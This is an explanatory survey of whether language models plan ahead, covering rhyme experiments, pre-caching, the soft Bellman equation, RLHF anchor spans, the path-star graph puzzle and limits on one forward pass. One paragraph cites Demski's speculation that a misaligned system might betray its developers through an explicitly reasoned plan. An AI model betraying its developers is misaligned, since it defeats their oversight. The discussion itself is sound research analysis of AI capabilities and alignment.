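In a good poem, the words before a rhyme lead up to it because the poet planned them. A model that has memorised the poem may only be recalling each word from the words before it. The test of removing the first line and the last word could be misleading here, because the model may also remember how the line ends. A better test is to suppress the representation of the final word. If the earlier words don't change, there was no backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen used newly generated first lines to avoid memorised couplets.

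A thermostat set to 20 degrees represents its goal, and changing that setting changes both the later temperature and the heating along the way. It could therefore pass a loose version of the tests for forward and backward planning. A good reason to exclude it is that it never predicts what its heating will do or considers alternatives. Another is that a person supplied its goal, just as Nainani and colleagues exclude goal words that are already in the prompt. This reason is weaker because people supply goals to planners too, such as checkmate for a chess program.

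A strong chess player may see the right move at once, even if its advantage only becomes clear five moves later. Years of practice can produce such a move without the player comparing options at the board, as in an amortised policy. Or the player may have a goal in mind, such as getting a knight to a certain square, and choose the move because it leads there. That would be planning toward a goal without comparing alternatives. An observer who sees only the move can't tell which happened.

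Having a goal is part of planning, but a system can pursue a goal without working out a route. Suppose two robots each walk a mile north every day, and only one has the pole stored as its destination. Their routes could be identical for weeks. If an engineer changes that destination to a weather station in the east, the robot will turn, while the other robot has no destination to change. But the robot with a destination might only be following a compass bearing toward it.

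### Selection and control

The thermostat and the robots reach their goals without comparing options. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control*. In selection, a process tries out options, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best it has found. Only the final output matters, so trying a bad option only wastes time. In control, a system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and every turn affects where it can go next.

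(Demski's "control" is broader than the planning-as-control described earlier, since it covers any system that steers, including one that doesn't plan.)

The distinction is informal, and Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about it. Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a game in which every move counts, but chooses each move by selection. According to Demski, the best way we know to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The quality of such a search is limited by the quality of the program's model of the world.

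Selection can also produce a controller that does no selecting itself. Training, for example, scores successive versions of a network and adjusts them accordingly, but the finished network may act by learned rules. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* makes a similar point about engineering, where a controller may minimise the expected cost under some model of a machine without representing that model anywhere.

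If researchers find no comparison of options inside a capable network, they have learned something about how it works, but they haven't shown that it is weak. Demski, responding to an essay that reserved "optimiser" for systems that search internally, thinks systems start to resemble agents before they reach that point.

Whether a network searches still matters, particularly in unfamiliar situations. Taufeeque and colleagues note that search algorithms, given enough computation, generalise very well to new problems. A network that only follows learned rules depends on those rules fitting the new problem. Demski suggests that a controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, but would not betray its developers through an explicitly reasoned plan. Demski adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident of this.

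### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman studies what a plan does after someone has made it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that organise what people do over time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) apply this theory to artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They start from the fact that the world can change while an agent deliberates, so an agent that reconsidered every option at every moment would never keep up.

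Committing to a plan leaves less to decide. A woman who has decided to attend an afternoon meeting still has to work out how to get there, but she can ignore options that would make her late. When she plans the rest of her day, she can assume she will be at the meeting. Plans can also leave details open. If she intends to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay for it, she can spend all her cash at lunch and buy the book with a card.

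A commitment has to be fairly stable, because a plan that the agent constantly reconsiders saves no effort, but it also has to give way when something important changes. Bratman and colleagues propose a filter that removes options incompatible with existing plans, and an override that lets the agent consider some of those options anyway.

A language model computes new probabilities for every token, but an earlier decision can still affect later tokens because the model can use its activations from earlier positions. For example, a representation of "night" formed at the line break could influence every word of the next line.

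The model might instead have no such representation and look back at "fright" each time it needs the rhyme, as most of the models that Ma and Rui tested seem to do. The need to rhyme still constrains it, but it hasn't committed to a word and can choose between "night", "light" and "sight" at the end. A model that had settled on "night" would have ruled out the others early, much as Bratman describes.

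Researchers could test whether a model has committed to an ending by pausing it halfway through a line that could end in either "night" or "light". If changing only the stored representation of "night" changed the last word, the earlier choice was constraining the later one. To test whether the commitment is stable, they could add a few words that make "light" a slightly better ending. A model that had committed to "night" would still produce it unless the new words made it clearly unsuitable, while a model that chose the ending again at each token would switch to "light".

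The text already written also constrains the model. Once the model has written "an", it can't change it, so "bookkeeper" no longer fits. The same would be true of a model that chose "an" without representing what would come next, so the constraint is not evidence of a plan.

### Which criteria each kind of planning requires

If a network meets some of these criteria and not others, there is no single answer to whether it plans, so researchers have to check each criterion separately. A network that meets a stronger criterion may not meet the weaker ones. For example, MuZero compares the predicted consequences of its moves, but it doesn't have to choose a final position and work back from it.

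In control problems, a network that plans at decision time has to represent alternative actions, evaluate their consequences and act on the result. It doesn't have to keep to a plan, since a model-predictive controller plans again after every action.

Proof construction mainly requires backward planning. The theorem is the goal, and the prover has to choose intermediate steps because they lead to it. The prover needs to compare alternatives only when it doesn't already have a route to the theorem.

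Someone solving a problem has to settle on a method, which then determines the steps. This requires forward and backward planning, although the goal they work from is a method rather than a particular word. They also need some commitment, since a solver who keeps switching methods may never finish. The student with the box didn't have to compare methods, because one that worked came to mind.

Experiments on couplets test forward and backward planning over about one line of verse. A positive result would show the model doing on a small scale what a problem solver does, but it would be weak evidence about whether the same model could compare the consequences of two commands before running one.

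## Whether the training objective rules out looking ahead

There would be little point in searching hidden activations for plans if training could never put them there. Some critics of language models believe it can't, because next-token prediction makes a model myopic, or short-sighted. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token.
2. The model therefore gains nothing by taking later tokens into account.
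3. So it cannot plan.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) begin *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* with a milder version of this idea, that one could reasonably expect the activations at each position to contain only information relevant to the next token. They then investigate why trained models' activations contain much more.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises. A network might acquire an ability that training never rewarded directly, just as a student who revises only for tomorrow's exam may still learn something that helps next year. The premises also have problems, starting with the claim that later tokens are irrelevant to predicting the next one.

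### What the next token's probability depends on

An autoregressive model relies on the chain rule of probability, which breaks the probability of a whole text into one factor per token. For a response of three tokens it is:

P(t₁, t₂, t₃) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

All these probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the formula leaves out. The relationship works in the other direction too. The probability of the first token is the sum of the probabilities of every complete response that begins with it:

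P(t₁) = Σ P(t₁, t₂, t₃), summed over all possible t₂ and t₃

Suppose the text "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time and "a clerk" 10% of the time. The ideal probabilities for the next token are 0.6 for "an" and 0.4 for "a". A model that based its prediction only on how common the two articles are in English might give "an" only 0.2. Its average penalty at the article would be about 1.05, compared with 0.67 for the ideal prediction. So a model can lower its penalty by using information about the noun before it reaches the noun.

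Looking ahead helps a model predict the next word when earlier words depend on later ones, usually because the author had the later ones in mind. For example, a grandmaster may move a knight because of what it will threaten four moves later, and a model that could work out the threat would predict the move better. Looking ahead doesn't help with a record of fair coin tosses. The probabilities of all the futures that begin with heads add up to one half, but a model can output one half without considering any of them.

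### The soft Bellman equation

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, develop this point by comparing language models with a type of model that looks ahead by construction. An energy-based model gives a single score R(w) to each complete response w, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp R(w) / Σ exp R(w′), summed over all possible responses w′

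An autoregressive model instead gives a score q(s, a) to each possible next token a, where s is the text so far. Blondel and colleagues show how to convert one kind of model into the other. They first divide R into a separate score r(s, a) for each token. If a score makes sense only for a complete response, such as whether Lean accepts a proof, the last token can carry all of it. The autoregressive scores are then:

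q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, a)

Here s + a is the text after adding token a, and the sum covers every possible next token. No tokens follow the one that ends a response, so its q is just r. The calculation starts from the possible endings and works backwards to the first token. The resulting autoregressive model gives every response exactly the same probability as the energy-based model. The conversion is a bijection, meaning that each set of scores r corresponds to exactly one set q, and subtracting V(s + a) from q recovers r.

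Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the soft Bellman equation. It is "soft" because every continuation contributes to V, though the highest-scoring ones contribute most. The ordinary Bellman equation takes only the best continuation. The soft version describes the best policy for an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

Suppose a model has to choose between tokens x and y. Token x scores 1 and has one continuation, which scores 0. Token y scores 0 and has two continuations, which score 2 each. Based on immediate scores alone, x gets a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 73%.

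Including the future reverses the preference. The soft value after x is log e⁰ = 0, so q for x is still 1. The soft value after y is log(e² + e²), or about 2.69, so q for y is 2.69. Token x now gets about 16% and y about 84%. Scoring the three complete responses gives the same answer:

| Response | Total score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and its continuation | 1 | 2.7 | 16% |
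| y and its first continuation | 2 | 7.4 | 42% |
| y and its second continuation | 2 | 7.4 | 42% |

A token's probability depends on the number of its continuations as well as their quality. If y had only one continuation, its probability would be 73% instead of 84%. Many poor continuations can outweigh a single good one. If one token led to 30 responses that each scored 0 and a second token led to a single response that scored 3, the first token would get 60%. This is the correct output for a predictor, which should estimate how likely each token is, but a planner seeking the best response would choose the second token.

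### Why training doesn't need to list every future

Nobody could carry out this conversion explicitly for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and computing V for the first token involves all of them. Converting in the other direction, to recover r along a given response, takes only about ten million scores.

A model trained on examples doesn't have to enumerate the continuations, because the frequencies in its training texts already reflect them. Suppose a large collection of texts contains the three responses above in the proportions 16%, 42% and 42%. Then y comes first in 84% of the texts, and a model minimises its average penalty by matching that frequency. Blondel and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, minimising the next-token penalty produces the same probabilities as training an energy-based model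 on complete responses. Teacher forcing, which grades each prediction against a fixed text, is therefore in principle as good as training on complete responses. Blondel and colleagues confirmed this using transformers with vocabularies and responses small enough for exact calculation. Both kinds of model converged to the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

The plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* concludes that a model which predicts perfectly is acting "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" matters because the theorem concerns the probabilities a model outputs, which many different computations could produce. The proof treats q as a table with an entry for every possible text and next token. Someone who filled in that table by counting frequencies in an unlimited supply of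 texts would have a perfect predictor that only looked up answers. A similar table satisfied the theorem about world models by Richens and colleagues.

The ideal case also assumes a model with enough capacity to represent any function. A real model has limited computation per token with which to estimate the value of every possible future from the preceding text. If a text describes a hard Sokoban puzzle and continues with "The shortest solution begins by pushing", the ideal prediction puts nearly all the probability on the right direction, but a real model may not be able to find that direction in a single forward pass.

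Blondel and colleagues derive a bound for imperfect models. If every score q is within ε of its ideal value, the divergence between the two models' probabilities is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum response length. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.001, the bound is 2, which still allows the probability of a typical response to be wrong by a factor of about seven. A large enough transformer can in principle make ε as small as desired, although the proof requires the network's activation vectors to get longer as the vocabulary grows. They conclude that when next-token training fails to teach planning, the cause is the difficulty of reaching the objective's minimum, not the objective itself.

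A perfect predictor of human text would also reproduce people's goals and mistakes. Given the opening moves of a game between two beginners, it would assign a blunder the probability that beginners would make it, even if it could calculate the refutation. If it continued a letter by someone planning a surprise party, the text would lead towards the party. Such a model takes the future into account to imitate an author. This does not settle whether it would pursue a goal that a user set for it.

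### How later errors shape earlier activations

Training scores each of a model's outputs only against the next token, but it also shapes the hidden activations according to how they affect later predictions. When the network processes the fifth word of a sentence, training compares its output with the sixth. The activations from the fifth word also influence later predictions through attention. If the network mispredicts the twelfth word, training traces part of the error back to those earlier activations and adjusts the parameters that produced them. The network can therefore learn to compute something at the fifth word that is useful only at the twelfth.

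Anticipating later text can help a model make better predictions, but pretraining does not teach it to choose a word for its effect on what follows. The training text is fixed, so the model's prediction of the sixth word has no effect on the seventh.

Wu, Morris and Levine tested how much models prepare for later words in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, published in 2024. They distinguish two reasons why activations might contain information that is useful later:

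- **Pre-caching:** the network computes something because it will help with a later token, even if it is irrelevant to the next one.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the network computes something to predict the next token, and it happens to be useful later as well.

To separate the two, they trained some models myopically. These models could still use earlier activations, but gradients from later errors were blocked from reaching those activations, so training did not reward pre-caching. The difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

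The first experiment used a task on which pre-caching should help a great deal. The model reads a series of random numbers. At each position it usually has to output the current number x, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this easily if it computes and stores sin(10x) as each number arrives, then adds up the stored values when it needs the sum. Computing all ten sines at once is much harder.

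The normally trained models learned to store the sines. With p at 0.3, their loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Probes also found the sine of the current number in the activations after the first layer. Even with p at 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed, the loss was 0.096 with normal training and 1.10 with myopic training.

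On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context with no incentive to prepare for later tokens. It did slightly better than the normally trained model at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but soon fell behind. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

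Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They suggest that larger models prepare for future tokens in a way that small ones cannot. This evidence is less direct because they took models that had already been trained normally and trained them further, either normally or myopically. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation, and even the largest model was very small by current standards.

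### Later findings on pre-caching

In 2026, Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in very small transformers trained on children's stories, which reached a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The difference from the GPT-2 result may come partly from the method. As they describe it, their version of myopic training also stops later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier activations for attention, which Wu and colleagues allowed. The myopic model had little trouble with syntax, such as identifying nouns and verbs. Pre-caching contributed more to estimating how far into the story a passage came.

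One artificial task shows why pre-caching can be essential. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer network can solve the task by marking each token that comes after an "A" and later collecting the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't reward them, and the myopic model failed to learn the task. Pre-caching is like taking notes in a lecture, which a student can do without knowing what questions will be on the exam, let alone planning the answers. It is therefore not by itself evidence of a plan.

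Rofin and colleagues identify another source of information about the future, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If it learns a computation because the result is useful at one position, it may perform the same computation at other positions where the result has no immediate use.

They found both effects in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. The signal from the next move did not measurably help the network learn the state of these squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing did. The network represented these squares less accurately than the ones that affected the next move.

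Rofin and colleagues then examined the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They removed individual features from its activations and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features with unusually large effects on later tokens often concerned code or the formal structure of a text. But a simple predictor, trained to predict tokens up to about five positions ahead from the activations, relied less on these features than on those that mainly affected the next token. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that lookahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

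That conclusion is reasonable for typical text, but the test could miss planning that happens only occasionally, such as at the end of a line of verse. The test also looks for particular nearby words, so it could miss a feature that tracks an open bracket in a program, which could influence much later text without identifying any specific word.

Evidence for breadcrumbs does not rule out planning either. In the example of "an accountant", representing "accountant" helps the network predict "an", the next token. Myopic training would therefore reward the network for forming that representation, and attention could reuse it to produce the noun. This would count as backward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, even though the network learned it entirely from next-token errors.

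### Reinforcement learning on whole responses

Reinforcement learning scores complete responses that the model wrote itself, so the premise that training rewards only the next token no longer holds. An early token becomes more probable if it tends to lead to a good ending.

Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for departing too far from the original model. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies this objective in the token-by-token Markov decision process described earlier. With equal weight on the score and the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Blondel and colleagues point out is an energy-based model:

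P_new(w) = P_old(w) exp R(w) / Σ P_old(w′) exp R(w′)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to a correct proof and 90% to a wrong one, and a checker scores them 3 and 0. The formula raises the correct proof's probability to 69%. If the two proofs start with different tokens, the probability of the correct proof's first token also rises to 69%, even though the checker scored only whole proofs.

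This ideal is harder to reach than in pretraining because developers have no collection of texts with the right frequencies. The model has to generate responses and learn from their scores, so it learns only about continuations it has tried.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models, such as Llama 2, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The RLHF models were worse at predicting text in all the collections tested, including conversations with chat assistants. They remained worse even after further training on the same kinds of text.

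The same models were very good at predicting their own text. When they continued their own responses, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the pretrained models. Li and colleagues also generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. For a typical prompt, 60 of the 100 RLHF responses shared a string of about ten words. When asked to compare Python with JavaScript, for example, an RLHF model used several phrases in the same order in most of its answers, with varying text between them. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they form an implicit blueprint for the response.

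They argue that some loss of predictive ability may be unavoidable in a model that acts. A plan is of little use to a model that samples each token from a wide range of options, because one unlucky choice can ruin the plan. Keeping to familiar phrases makes the model's later text more predictable, and so easier to plan around. But a good predictor of human text has to preserve all the uncertainty about what people might write.

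The argument is plausible, but the evidence for a blueprint is weaker than that word implies. A politician who gives the same speech in every town also repeats phrases in a fixed order, without planning the speech again each time. Li and colleagues found that probes could predict up to three tokens beyond the next one more accurately in an RLHF model than in its pretrained version. But they acknowledge that the RLHF model's text is more predictable, which would help a probe even if the model had no plan. They did not change the activations to test whether a supposed blueprint caused the later phrases.

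*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) suggests that much of this predictability was already available in the pretrained model. The paper measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Training a model to be a helpful assistant reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. But starting a pretrained model's response with typical assistant wording, such as "Sure", had a similar effect without further training. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that assistant training mainly steers a model towards predictable paths it had already learned. The branching factor also tends to fall as any response gets longer, even in pretrained models, so a narrowing range of options is not a sign that a model has committed to a plan.

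Reinforcement learning for reasoning can narrow the range of approaches a model uses in a similar way. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that when k is large, such as 512, models trained by reinforcement learning solve fewer problems than the pretrained models they came from. Training makes them more reliable at using approaches that already worked some of the time, but they also stop using others that would have solved different problems.

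Reinforcement learning may also do more than select among existing habits. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that find a path from one point in a network to another. Models trained to imitate example paths can rely on which points tend to appear together, even when that doesn't lead to the target. Reinforcement learning does better, mainly because the model tries paths of its own. With policy gradient, the simplest version, the model's paths still become less varied as training continues. Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action as q does in the soft Bellman equation, preserves more of that variety.

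## Objections from training, computation and accumulated error

Someone can accept that an ideal next-token predictor takes the future into account and still expect real models to plan badly. Training might produce a model that relies on a shortcut instead of lookahead, one forward pass might do too little computation, or small mistakes might add up over a long output.

### The path-star graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) contains the best-known argument from training. It presents a puzzle, designed for the paper, that is easy to solve but that networks trained on next-token prediction fail to learn. The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead outwards from a central point. The points, or nodes, have random numbers as names. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the central node as the start, and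 a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal.

Suppose the connections are 3→6, 5→4, 9→1, 8→3, 4→9 and 5→8, the start is 5 and the goal is 1. The correct path is 5, 4, 9, 1. It is easiest to find by working backwards, because only 9 leads to 1, only 4 leads to 9, and only 5 leads to 4. Writing the 4 is the hard step, because 5 also leads to 8 and the two connections from 5 don't show which one leads to the goal.

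Teacher forcing lets a network avoid this work during training. When the network is trained to predict the 9, the input already contains the correct 4, so it only has to look up the connection that starts at 4. It can predict every later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its coach.

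Once the network has learned the lookup, only the first node after the start still requires it to trace the path, and that node provides very little guidance for learning how. Suppose tracing the path takes four steps, with ten possible operations at each, and only one combination is correct. A network with three steps right would predict the first node no better than one with none right, so training could not improve it gradually. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task from the first node alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

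The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 examples per graph size, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly but chose an arm at random on new graphs of the same size, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. When given a randomly chosen first node, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, which confirms that they had learned the lookup.

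The same networks could learn the puzzle when they had to write the path from the goal back to the start, so they were capable of the necessary steps. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the correct preceding nodes with uninformative placeholders, which forced the network to predict the whole path from the graph. Most of the networks trained this way could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, networks did learn to choose the right arm.

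If a model has a good plan but makes a mistake while writing it down, a program can detect the mistake and have the model try again. A network that fails the path-star puzzle has no such plan. With five arms, a program that checked each answer and asked again after a wrong one would find the right path within ten attempts 89% of the time, but the program would then be doing the search by trial and error.

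Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the problem extends to richer tasks. A novelist may decide on a backstory first, because it will resolve the conflict that opens the book. A model trained on the finished novel sees the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it may learn to deduce the resolution from them without learning how the author planned the opening.

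### Making the puzzle learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers fail the standard puzzle even with only nine nodes, but found several small changes that let them learn it with ordinary teacher forcing. One was to hide or replace some of the correct preceding nodes during training. Another was to let the goal be any node on an arm, not just the last. Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain branching trees before testing on path-star graphs.

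Frydenlund explains these results by decomposition. A network that sometimes trains on goals two steps away can learn to trace two steps, then build on that to trace three. In the original puzzle every goal is equally far away, so the network has no easier cases to learn from. The Clever Hans cheat still works when arm lengths vary, yet the network learns the puzzle, so the cheat cannot be the whole explanation.

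In one experiment, Frydenlund trained networks to begin by listing the first and last node of every arm. This requires no choice between arms, but the networks learned it in only 4 of 80 trials. They could identify the first nodes and the last nodes but could not match them up. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm, not in planning. That conclusion depends on a narrow sense of planning, limited to choosing between options. A planner also has to work out where each option leads, which these networks failed to learn.

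None of the changes worked well on larger graphs, and some depended on other details of the setup. When Frydenlund varied the goal but restored the other original conditions, including a fixed set of training examples, only 3 of 20 trials succeeded.

The other approach is to change the training objective. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict several tokens at each position, but still had them generate one token at a time. On graphs with two arms, networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

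To find out why, they analysed a simplified two-layer network on a graph with one node between the start and the goal. The extra prediction is of the goal and is made directly from the first layer's output, so its errors train that layer to locate the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that leads to it. The network therefore works backwards from the goal, even though it outputs the path in forward order. Attention patterns in a larger, standard transformer looked similar.

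They also trained networks on trees that branch at every node, where looking up the previous node never determines the next one. Networks trained with next-token prediction began to learn this task as data and network size increased, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. In a logic task, the network had to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list held. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token prediction to 87% when the network predicted seven tokens.

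Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own hidden activations at the next position from the current activations and the next token. This encourages the activations at each position to summarise everything in the text so far that matters for what comes later. With 200,000 examples, as in the original experiment, their networks solved close to 100% of path-star puzzles with two, five or seven arms. Multi-token prediction failed on at least one of the three sizes. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary language, where a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8% with next-token prediction.

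Bachmann later helped develop a method that changes how the network generates text as well as how it learns. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a network pause before it writes a token and feed its hidden activations back in as extra inputs several times. They train each extra step to predict one of the tokens that actually follow. The steps can exchange information in both directions, so a prediction about a later token can change the choice of the next one.

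A 4×4 Sudoku shows why this could help. The first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3, but if a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1. Noci and colleagues' method, latent lookahead, raised accuracy on these small puzzles from 78% to 93.5%. Adding ordinary layers helped much less, and a network with 32 layers reached only 80%. On full 9×9 puzzles, latent lookahead raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%, and on mazes only from 18.5% to 21.5%. When the researchers added the method to small pretrained language models, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary training.

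A network can also learn the puzzle from next-token prediction if it memorises the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one path-star graph throughout training instead of a new graph in every prompt. They trained the network on the individual connections, in both directions, and on the paths to some of the goals, then tested it on paths to the other goals. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, it chose the right first node with accuracy as high as 100%, even when training on paths covered only that node.

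The network could do this because it stored nodes on the same arm as similar lists of numbers. To choose an arm, it only had to pick the node next to the start whose list was most similar to the goal's. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows a city can set off in the right direction without tracing the route, while a visitor with a shuffled list of street connections has to trace it. The network's success shows that next-token prediction can teach the hardest step, but it doesn't show that the network searches, since it may be using an amortised policy.

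The original failure therefore comes from three causes combined. The format makes every step but one trivial, the data contain no easier cases, and the objective rewards only next-token prediction. Changing any one of these can make small graphs learnable. Natural text has a more varied structure than path-star graphs, so the failure may be less severe there. But the objection still shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly without learning lookahead, even when it has the capacity for it.

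### What one forward pass can compute

Choosing the right arm also takes computation. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that an autoregressive model has to trace the path back to the centre before it can write that single token. Kambhampati, the planning researcher who developed LLM-Modulo, bases a general objection on this kind of limit. Search takes longer on harder problems, but a language model spends about the same time on each token however hard the problem is. He concludes that the model cannot be searching in any principled way when it produces a token.

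Complexity theory makes the limit more precise. A forward pass involves an enormous number of operations, but most of them run in parallel. The number of sequential stages depends on the number of layers, which doesn't grow with the problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that standard transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit with many components working in parallel can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, however large the input.

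Sorting a list and multiplying two numbers are both in TC⁰. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that checking whether one node in a graph can be reached from another is outside TC⁰. If they are right, any given transformer will be unable to do this check reliably in one forward pass once the graphs are large enough.

That limit can be high, because a network does not need a separate layer for every step of a path. Once it has computed which nodes are two steps away from each node, it can combine these results to find the nodes four steps away, then eight, and ten such doublings cover more than a thousand steps. The number of layers therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the path length. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that this many layers is both necessary and sufficient.

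Ye and colleagues prove an exact limit for a simplified transformer whose weights are never negative. With L layers, it can determine which nodes are connected in any graph where connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, but not in every graph where some are farther apart. In their experiments, two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 steps and three-layer networks up to 27. The formula can't simply be extended to a 40-layer network, because activations in this design double in size at every layer.

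Intermediate tokens raise the limit on sequential computation because the model feeds each one back into its first layer. A 40-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens can chain up to 400,000 layer computations. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of intermediate tokens can grow polynomially with input length, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including finding paths in graphs. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can simulate any computer program. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

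Kambhampati's premise is roughly right about a single token but not about a whole response, since a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. It also does not rule out search within one forward pass, because a network can examine many paths in parallel.

### Teaching a transformer to search a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether a transformer can learn such a parallel search. They trained small networks to predict the next node on a path to a goal, given a graph, a start and the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver has to search before it can tell which direction is right. The graphs had one-way connections and no loops. Finding a path in such a graph is equivalent to finding a proof in a simple logic where every rule has the form "if A, then B".

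Training on random graphs did not teach the networks to search far ahead, because most random graphs need a lookahead of only one or two. The researchers then generated graphs with an even spread of lookaheads and removed patterns that would let a network guess the answer. What a six-layer network learned from 883 million examples depended heavily on which distribution they came from. With the balanced graphs, it was nearly perfect, including on types of graph it had not trained on. When the training graphs had lookaheads of up to 12, the network could handle 13 and 14, but no more.

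The researchers changed individual attention connections and inputs to see which changes affected the answer. The results indicate that each node's activations store a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets for all the nodes at once, so the distance the network can search grows exponentially with the number of layers. The network then picks the neighbour of the start that leads to the goal. This is a form of search, even though the network never follows one path at a time.

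Networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got bigger, and adding parameters did not solve this. Networks that wrote out their search needed fewer layers but still struggled with bigger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training is unlikely to give future transformers a robust ability to search. Their evidence comes from very small networks trained from scratch, so it is a weak basis for predictions about frontier models, which are trained differently and have since learned to write long valid plans. Their main networks also let every position read every other, which ordinary language models do not allow.

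Ye and colleagues found another way training data can prevent a network from using its full depth. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although the paths in these, at most nine steps long, were short enough for it to trace. It had learned to guess that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours, which is usually true in random graphs. In their analysis, training graphs with paths too long for the network to trace reinforce this guess. When those graphs were removed from the training data, networks, including standard transformers, learned the general method of tracing paths.

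The objection from computation still shows that a model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work in its hidden activations before producing the next token. A long enough serial search therefore requires the model to write out intermediate steps or to have a looped design. Within that limit, a network may search or rely on a shortcut, and the time it takes per token does not show which.

### LeCun's formula for accumulated error

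LeCun's argument applies even to a model that has learned to predict well. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the response outside the set of correct answers, and that the model can never return to it. The probability that a response of n tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

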